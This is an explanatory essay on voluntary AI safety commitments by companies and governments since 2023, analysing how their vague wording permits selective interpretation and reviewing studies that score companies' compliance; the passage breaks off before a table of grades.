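# How Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Are Selectively Interpreted, Cited and Applied

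## What have AI developers and governments promised?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies and governments have made, without being legally required to, about how they will build and release powerful AI systems. The main ones date from 2023 onwards. Groups of companies or countries agreed to some of them at summits or at the White House, and individual developers published others as policies on their own models. The promises include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting them from theft and telling the public what they can do.

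Most of the joint commitments leave key terms undefined and name nobody to settle what they mean. A company can therefore emphasize the clauses it has carried out, interpret an inconvenient term narrowly, or leave a clause unmentioned. Critics and governments can also read the commitments selectively. Whether such a reading is fair depends first on the words the signatories agreed to.

### Soft law

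Lawyers use the term soft law for written norms, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that guide behaviour but that no court enforces directly. No court will order a company to keep a promise it made at a summit, but a regulator may have other grounds to act. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Cato Institute, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish AI companies that fail to keep their public commitments.

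Governments turn to soft law largely because it is quick. The Biden administration announced its first set of company promises in July 2023. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, told clients that binding rules would take time to pass into law and that the promises offered some accountability in the meantime. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) similarly described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

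Voluntary commitments appeal to companies because they allow flexibility. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company can try different ways of meeting a voluntary measure, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. They also warn that, with no penalty for failure, a company may decline to take part, claim to take part while doing nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on its suppliers and competitors changing too, because voluntary measures rarely shift whole markets.

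### The texts of 2023

Seven companies made the first promises to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen agreed to eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate. The other five commitments cover information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated content, research on risks to society,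 and work on society's greatest challenges.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the existing frontier. The companies intend to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Nobody had the job of checking compliance. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, immediately pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues, writing two years later, treat the lack of monitoring as a basic design flaw. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments that the Biden administration obtained have not been withdrawn.

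Governments made the Bletchley Declaration and addressed it mostly to one another. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it in November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They undertook to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and to build policies in response. They also affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through safety testing. The declaration does not require reporting or set up a body to monitor whether anyone acts on it.

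In a separate promise at the same summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Two days before Bletchley, the G7 leaders published an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It is usually called the Hiroshima code because it came out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency. Its eleven actions for developers include identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, starting before release, and reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. The G7 governments endorsed the code and invited developers to follow it, but it launched without a list of company signatories. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental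 body of mostly rich countries, has run a scheme in which companies report on their own practice under the code. Outsiders can read these reports, but each company writes its own.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 go further than any other joint company text. The UK and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit with an unusually broad group of sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition to the list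 in February 2025.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the lifecycle, including before deployment. Under the second, they set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them. The third covers the safeguards for keeping risk within those thresholds. The fourth contains the strongest promise in any of these texts. Companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't apply safeguards that keep the risk below their thresholds.

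Signatories of the Seoul commitments also promised to show how they had done all this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The joint text listed the topics these further commitments should cover, and each company was to set its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

The provisions for checking compliance are again weak. The seventh paragraph commits companies to public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The eighth commits them to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and in judging whether the company follows its framework. The commentary *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* observes that a company can satisfy this commitment by explaining that no outsider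 is involved.

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union affirmed their shared dedication to international cooperation on AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations signed a ministerial statement a day later, agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Companies also had a deadline for their own thresholds.

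### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI calls its the Risk Management Framework.

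Most of these frameworks share a mechanism, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes. The company first describes how a model could lead to catastrophe, such as a small group using it to make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, which is the ability a model would need for that to happen. It tests models during training and before release, and is supposed to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would understate the danger. If the tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and in most cases for a halt if the company can't put them in place.

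In Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can look for that ability with an uplift trial, which compares how far two groups of people without specialist training get on parts of the task, one with the model's help and one without. If the group with the model did far better, the company would treat the model as past the threshold and have to apply stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), limits on who gets access, and tighter security around the weights. The policy at that time required the company to hold back the model until those safeguards were in place.

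In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had become markedly better at tasks involved in cyberattacks. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* in Tech Policy Press, Google also reported that the model had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold". Google sets this threshold below the dangerous level so that it has time to prepare.

The frameworks are similar but differ in substance. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of these; it deals with risks to the company's business customers, such as malware and insecure code. All twelve had some provision for updates. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index by METR, showed at about the same time that, among the remaining Seoul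 signatories, IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents and six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework.

### Three later texts

Legislators have since built on the frameworks. Signing the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code sets out how companies can meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, a law also from 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks.

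The newest commitment is again voluntary and has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some outlets, including Infosecurity Magazine in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, call it an accord on super intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee.

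| Text | Date | Who joined | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Red-teaming, security of model weights, public reporting | Nobody appointed |
| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7 governments, for developers to follow | Reduce risks across the lifecycle, report capabilities and limits | Nobody appointed; companies can report on themselves through the OECD |
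| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared risks, build policies in response | Nobody appointed |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Set thresholds, publish a framework, halt in the extreme | Nobody appointed |
| Safety frameworks | From September 2023 | 12 companies by December 2025 | Test models, apply safeguards at thresholds | Mostly the company itself |
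| EU code of practice | 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | Keep a framework, report on models | EU AI Office |
| SB 53 | 2025 | Binding on large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow a framework | State of California |
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Auditors whom each company chooses |

### Where the wording leaves room

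Four features of these texts let people who use them reach different conclusions about what a company owes.

The most obvious room for interpretation is in the vocabulary. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs of the Seoul text. In one place it governs whether a company assesses risk before and during training at all. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) is about that clause and the one on transparency. The Seoul text also leaves "severe" and "intolerable" undefined, partly on purpose, since the signatories were to define them through their own thresholds. The older White House text is also vague, but without that justification. Companies there "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to. The text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had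 done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn its eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators to score the companies.

Company thresholds reduce this vagueness but don't remove it, and each company defines its threshold differently. In the biological weapons passages that METR quotes, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that is dangerous but no more so than its rivals could cross OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but, on a literal reading, never cross Meta's. All three companies could accurately say that they have set thresholds for severe risk. METR adds that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so there is no outside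 standard for judging the three thresholds.

The scope of the Seoul commitments is also uncertain. They apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They don't specify which tests show a match or on what date to make the comparison. The threshold changes with every release, and a company whose best model is slightly behind can argue that it has no frontier model. It is also unclear whether "deploy" includes internal use. A developer may use a new model among its own staff for months before any customer sees it, and *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* regrets that the text contains nothing on this. A reader can cite the phrase "across the AI lifecycle" to argue that internal use is covered, or the lack of any explicit mention to argue that it isn't.

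The voluntary texts have no judge or arbitrator to settle disagreements about their meaning, as contracts do. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment promised "robust" internal controls, and the Cato Institute, which on the whole welcomes the document, asks what agency or document would determine whether controls are robust. Within the companies, insiders make these judgments. At Cohere the chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is safe to release, and at Microsoft executive officers or their delegates decide. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has kept to its policy, but the review covers only procedure. Williams and Freund note that on matters of substance the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, surveyed the frameworks in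 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and concluded that even the fuller recent versions have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

Finally, those who make a promise can usually change it. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. A decent argument for this is that nobody in 2023 knew how to measure many of these risks, and a framework that its developer could never correct would soon be useless. But developers can use the right to revise to weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them. Microsoft's framework allows that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements", and Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine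 versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and the February 2026 version dropped the company's pledge to pause. Companies have also promised different things about how they will make revisions. Anthropic promised to have its board approve changes, publish them before they take effect and record them in a change log, while xAI wrote only that it intends to publish updates.

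## When is a reading selective, and when is it a fair interpretation, a breach or an open revision?

A reading of a promise is selective when the reader chooses clauses or meanings according to their own interests instead of applying a rule evenly. For example, a company reads selectively if it counts a launch as a "release" when announcing its successes but not when a safety report is due.

Voluntary commitments are especially open to selective reading. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures international agreements by three properties that can vary independently. Obligation is the legal force of a promise, precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply it. The Seoul commitments are low in obligation and delegation, and their precision varies from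 clause to clause.

Vague rules can work well when their interpretation is delegated to a third party. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a very loose phrase, but courts and agencies have built up precedent about what it covers. Abbott and colleagues observe that without such institutions, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. They were writing about states, but a developer interpreting its own safety framework is in much the same position. They add that vagueness is usually a deliberate political choice rather than the result of poor drafting.

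### What a selective reading is not

Four other things look similar from outside. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model before release:

| What it is | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Good-faith interpretation | Treats minor updates as the same model, has always done so, and tells the public |
| Breach | Releases an entirely new model without testing it |
| Announced revision | Publishes a new policy, before the next launch, that limits testing to its largest models |
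| Decoupling | Writes a testing policy and hires a team, but releases models on the same schedule whatever the team finds |
| Selective reading | Advertises an update as a new model but calls it the same model when tests are due |

In *A Theory of Contestation*, the political scientist Antje Wiener (2017) expects disputes wherever people with different backgrounds apply a shared norm, and more disputes over broad norms than over detailed standards. In her fishing example, someone who knows the permitted mesh size for nets knows everything needed to comply, but someone who knows only that fishing should be sustainable does not. A promise to keep severe risks tolerable is more like the sustainability norm than the mesh-size rule. Wiener (2020) reports a stronger view from critical research on norms, that only a contested norm can be a good one. A dispute about a commitment is therefore no evidence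 that either side is acting in bad faith.

Wiener also points out that people don't have equal access to these disputes. Government negotiators can shape a fishing treaty, but an individual fisher can only follow the quota or oppose it. Similarly, a company that drafts its own framework can decide in advance what a term means, while the public can usually only object afterwards.

A breach is conduct that no reasonable reading of the promise would allow. Abbott and colleagues explain that, in international law, a state can be responsible for a breach without proof that it intended one. The same approach makes sense for voluntary promises, because a company that misses a deadline through disorganization has still missed it. A company may also defend a breach with a strained interpretation.

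Announced revisions are a normal part of international agreements. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, but the other parties can see that it has left. A company that openly weakens its promise may deserve criticism, but it isn't misdescribing its commitment. In a selective reading, the company keeps the words but changes what it takes them to require, and outsiders may not notice.

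Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt policies, offices and programmes partly because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy by doing so whether or not the work improves. When the formal structure conflicts with practical demands, organisations often keep the structure but loosen its connection to the work. They make goals vague, leave professionals to sort out problems informally, and make inspection a formality. In their example, hospitals define their task as treating patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders help maintain the gap by accepting credentials at face value.

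Corporate compliance departments may work this way. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec notes that US law often reduces liability for companies that have an "effective" internal compliance structure, but finds little evidence that such structures reduce prohibited conduct.

A decoupled company needn't make any claim about what its promise means, and its staff needn't deceive anyone. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence and good faith that keep these organisations running as "in no way fraudulent". But if the company cites having a testing team as proof that it tests every model, it is also reading the promise selectively.

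### Four forms

The simplest form of selective reading is to stress favoured principles. A company that signed the White House commitments could answer every question about them by describing its research on society's greatest challenges, and never mention the security of its model weights. Leaving out a clause is selective only if the clause bears on the question, so a company doesn't have to list all eight commitments in every press release.

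A reader can also narrow a term so that the promise covers fewer models, moments or risks. Similar tactics are well documented in tax and accounting. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) calls them creative compliance, which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, British employers once avoided national insurance contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the contributions to bonuses paid in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, some employers switched to fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on one.

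The "orphan subsidiary" was more elaborate. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts and losses in their group accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent held more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. A parent could take exactly half the shares, leave the other half to its bank, and let each appoint half the directors, with two votes for each of the parent's directors and one for each of the bank's. The parent then controlled every decision, but the company did not legally count as its subsidiary, so the debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

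These companies changed their conduct to fit the wording, whereas a selective reader keeps the same conduct and reinterprets the wording. A company can do both at once, for example by renaming a product launch so that a promise about launches no longer seems to apply.

Some readers unfairly add a condition that nobody wrote down, so that "We will publish our test results" becomes "we will publish them if our competitors do". Many agreements contain conditions from the start, and relying on those is fair. For example, the UN climate convention requires countries to take various actions only after considering their own development priorities.

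The remaining form is to substitute an easier act for the promised one. UK company law requires accounts to give a "true and fair view", even if that means departing from more specific rules. According to McBarnet, some argued that a company could comply by putting the true and fair version in the notes and leaving the numbers as the specific rules produced them. But analysts and banks calculate a company's ratios from the numbers, not the notes. An AI developer would do something comparable if it promised test results but instead published an essay on its approach to safety.

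Better drafting doesn't reliably prevent selective reading. Abbott and colleagues expect general wording to leave more room for self-interested interpretation, at least where nobody has clear authority to interpret it. They accept that there are exceptions, such as a "drive slowly" sign, which might slow traffic more than a 55 mph limit would if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten below normal. McBarnet's cases show how exact rules help people who want to get around them. But when Parliament eventually replaced the definition of a subsidiary with a broad one based on actual control, companies responded with 50-50 joint ventures in which, they claimed, neither partner had control. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the same dilemma for law generally: narrow rules may not keep up with evasion, while broad standards cover too much conduct.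 Judging a reading therefore requires looking at the reader's behaviour as well as the wording.

### Five tests

The tests below adapt the way lawyers argue about treaties, which Abbott and colleagues say centres on a rule's text, purpose and history. They also take account of the tactics McBarnet describes, but they are not a recognised legal standard.

1. Fit with the text: do the words allow this reading, in their ordinary sense and alongside the other clauses?
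2. Fit with earlier statements: does it match what the author of the promise said about it when making it?
3. Evenness: does the reader use the same meaning when it is inconvenient, and for rivals and allies alike?
4. Timing: did the reader state this meaning before knowing whom it would help?
5. Openness: has the reader told the people affected what meaning is in use, and acknowledged any clause that points the other way?

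Evenness deserves the most weight because it is closest to the definition of selective reading. Failing the text test shows that a reading is wrong, and may show that the company has committed a breach, but it doesn't show that the reading is selective, because a person can be wrong honestly and consistently. Earlier statements help most when a promise has one author. They help less with the Seoul commitments, because the sixteen original signatories may have understood the same sentence differently when they agreed to it.

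The timing of a reading can help show whether it is selective, but a well-advised company can plan for this. UK judges once rejected a tax scheme after observing that its circle of transactions had "no business purpose" and was "all over by lunch". Advisers responded by building a business purpose into later schemes and recording it through what one of them, speaking to McBarnet, called "careful minuting". An AI company could likewise record a convenient definition long before it needed one.

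Openness matters because, as McBarnet notes, a claim of compliance often succeeds only because nobody contests it. People can't contest an interpretation they have never seen. But a reader can be entirely open about a selective reading, so openness alone is weak evidence that a reading is fair.

### A constructed case: the paid preview

The following case is invented. In January an AI firm promises to publish safety test results for each new model "on release". In an accompanying blog post, it explains that people who rely on a model deserve to know its risks. In June the firm offers a new model to all paying subscribers, calls it a preview, and publishes no results. When a journalist asks why, the firm replies that a preview isn't a release and that the results will follow with the full launch in August.

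The firm has some room for interpretation because the promise doesn't define "release", and software companies do distinguish previews from finished products. That distinction would be convincing if the firm had given the model to fifty outside testers under a confidentiality agreement, but it is strained when anyone with a bank card can use the model.

The firm's earlier statement counts against it. The firm said its reason for publishing results was that people rely on its models, and paying subscribers are relying on them in June.

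The firm does badly on evenness. In March it previewed a different model, which did well in its safety tests, and published those results the same day. Its June advertisements also told subscribers that the new model had been "released". There may be an innocent explanation, such as tests that took longer than expected. In that case the accurate answer to the journalist would have been that the results were late.

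The timing is also poor, since the firm first mentioned its definition three days into the preview, after the journalist's question. Its openness is mixed, because it gave the journalist a clear answer and a date but did not tell subscribers on the sign-up page that results were missing.

The tests indicate that the firm read the promise selectively by narrowing "release". If in January it had defined release as full launch, withheld the March results as well and told its subscribers, the June preview would follow from a fair interpretation of a rather weak promise. If it had amended the promise in May and said so, this would be an open revision. If it launched the model in August without results, it would be in breach even on its own reading. The facts were messier in a real dispute over previews, which involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

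### The same case with a campaigner

Now suppose a campaigner says that the firm broke its promise in April, when its own staff began using the model. She argues that "release" includes internal use.

Her reading fits the text less well than the firm's. Releasing a model ordinarily means making it available outside the firm, and in April it was still only in use internally. Her argument would be stronger if the firm had promised results when it "deployed" a model, the less clear word used in the Seoul commitments. The January blog post supports her only a little, since the people who rely on a model could include employees only on a loose reading.

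She also applies her definition of "release", which includes internal use, inconsistently. That same spring she praised a rival firm for publishing results on release, although its staff had been using its model for months. On timing, her organisation's February guide to company promises used "release" to mean a public launch, and she adopted the wider meaning when her campaign against the first firm began. She does well on openness, because she states her definition and explains why internal use worries her.

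The campaigner is therefore also reading selectively, because she widens the term. Her worry may still be justified, since a dangerous model can do harm inside a company. That is a good argument for a broader promise, and she can make it without claiming that the firm has already made one.

Critics who read a commitment broadly often say that they are defending its spirit. An appeal to purpose should face the same five tests as an appeal to wording, because people can also invoke the spirit of a rule for their own convenience. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021), a study based on interviews and focus groups during the UK's Covid lockdown, found people who justified breaching the restrictions by saying they were keeping to the spirit of the law. McBarnet, who would like companies to respect the purpose of the law as well as its letter, acknowledges that opponents can portray a regulator's broad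 powers as "creative control".

### Can a vague promise be distorted?

A vague text can still be distorted, because even vague words have clear cases. Drivers may disagree about whether 40 mph is slow, but they all agree that 90 mph is not.

The objection is stronger for the vaguest promises. Abbott and colleagues cite a North American labour agreement that requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and they say that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. The White House promise about trust and safety teams is not much more specific. The text test may not show whether a reading of such wording is selective. The evenness and timing tests still can, because they compare a reader's statements with one another and don't depend on the text having one correct meaning.

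Readers also make vague texts more definite by arguing about them. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* points out that governments that reject a norm almost always explain why, and give it a particular meaning by doing so, which helps stabilise it. When the firm in the constructed case says a preview isn't a release, it takes a position on what a release is, and others can hold it to that position at its next launch.

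Scholars disagree about how far these meanings become fixed. *Contestation ‘all the way down’?* (2016) argues that even Wiener's theory, which starts from the idea that norms are open to dispute, ends up treating norms as facts. The tests don't require settling this disagreement, provided that each reader uses the same meaning from one case to the next.

### Can anyone observe a motive?

Outsiders can find evidence that a reading is selective without knowing the reader's motives. They can check whether the reader's interests predict the chosen meaning better than any stated rule does. If a firm counted previews as releases in the four cases where its test results were good, but not in the three where they were bad, that pattern would be evidence of selectivity even if its executives sincerely believed each explanation they gave. Calling a reading selective is therefore a weaker charge than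 calling it dishonest, and it needs less proof.

The objection is still fairly strong when there is only one case. A company that has interpreted a promise once, in its own favour, may be following a rule that it would also follow against its interests. If it stated no definition beforehand and has no record to compare, an observer can fairly call the reading convenient, but not yet selective. Better evidence would come from a later case in which the same reading would disadvantage the company.

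## Which commitments are carried out and which are neglected?

A pattern across many promises can show that a company interprets them selectively, but a single case rarely does. AI developers reliably keep commitments that resemble ordinary business, such as describing what a new model can do. They are much less reliable about sharing safety information with governments or publishing the results of attacks on their own models. Some of this apparent neglect has innocent causes, and some may not be real, because outsiders can see only what companies publish.

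### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on their thirty indicators for each of the sixteen White House signatories, making 480 judgments in total. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. For example, one indicator is whether the company has an insider threat detection programme to catch staff who might steal a model.

A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator describes. The researchers collected model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies published up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about three-quarters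 of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce scored 50%, and the other seven scored less than half. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%).

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score may partly reflect a late start. Among the earlier signatories, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Time doesn't explain that gap, because both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises matched the July group's existing business better.

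Wang and colleagues give the average for all sixteen companies as 53.3% (the figure used here) in the preprint and 52% in the abstract of the published conference paper.

### What every company does and what none does

Scores vary widely from one promise to another, which the averages don't show. The table below uses the study's company-by-company scores to count how many companies earned each point. It separates the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, from the other ten companies.

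| Promise | All 16 | Forum members (6) | Others (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Report limitations | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Support AI training for students and workers | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Red-team models internally | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Report results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
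| Red-team for every risk listed in the text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Share information with government | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every company got a perfect score for joining a forum, but this is a modest achievement. They all earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members exchange sensitive information about risks there. Only seven companies earned the separate point for belonging to a forum where members do exchange such information, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum.

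Wang and colleagues gave the point for sharing information with government only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They gave no credit for selling AI to the government, testifying to Congress or answering investigators. That seems right, since companies would do all of these without having promised anything.

The zero for helping citizens is partly due to strict scoring. The promise covers the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund to improve AI literacy among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point because its description of the fund mentioned only capabilities. The scorers were more generous on other promises. Google earned its point for reporting limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report. Meta earned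 the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. With looser scoring, a few companies might have scored above zero on helping citizens, but the promise would still not have counted as widely kept.

Neglecting a commitment counts as selective interpretation only when the company also makes a claim about what the commitment requires. Meta made such a claim when it said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. This reading has some basis in the text, because governments and other companies can read public documents. But the White House text has a separate commitment on public reporting, so under Meta's reading the information-sharing commitment would add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore gave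 credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They also rejected Salesforce's claim to have encouraged outsiders to find flaws, because the company did not say that its bug bounty, which pays people who report security weaknesses, covered its own AI systems.

### Two misleading averages

Watermarking and provenance, the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, has by far the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2%. But Wang and colleagues gave half the companies full marks by default because they didn't make models that generate audio or images. These default marks make up about an eighth of all the points in the study.

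The other eight companies still averaged about 84%, which is higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for labelling content. Apple was the exception, scoring zero. It said it intended to label AI-generated images but had published no evidence of doing so.

Protecting model weights has the lowest average score, for which the preprint gives two figures, 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, a data analytics company, which an appendix awards by default because, as far as the researchers know, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models. The preprint's text instead counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%, and says no company scored above 66.7%. The table above omits weight security because Palantir's default marks would distort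 the counts.

### What the safety frameworks contain

The Seoul commitments give outsiders an easier first test, because every signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in June 2026 that Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still hadn't published one. They missed the deadline however one interprets "severe" or "frontier", so this is a breach rather than a selective reading.

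*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the commitments in twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

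Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many of the criteria go well beyond the Seoul text. They call the benchmark aspirational, and the low scores don't mean that companies broke 82% of the Seoul commitments. It is more useful to compare companies with what their competitors already promise. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from among the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

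All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, a weakness that bears directly on the Seoul promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The low scores often resulted from using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly concludes that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Most companies have therefore produced the promised document but largely failed to define in it how much risk is intolerable.

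Companies lag furthest behind the best of their competitors on governance. Combining the best governance provisions would give a score of 75%, but the median is 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies didn't mention internal audit. Most companies also keep discretion over important decisions by using phrases like "as appropriate" for actions as significant as pausing development.

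### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute covers fewer companies but looks at practice as well as published policy. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

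The table shows the grades for safety frameworks alongside the companies' participation in voluntary schemes.

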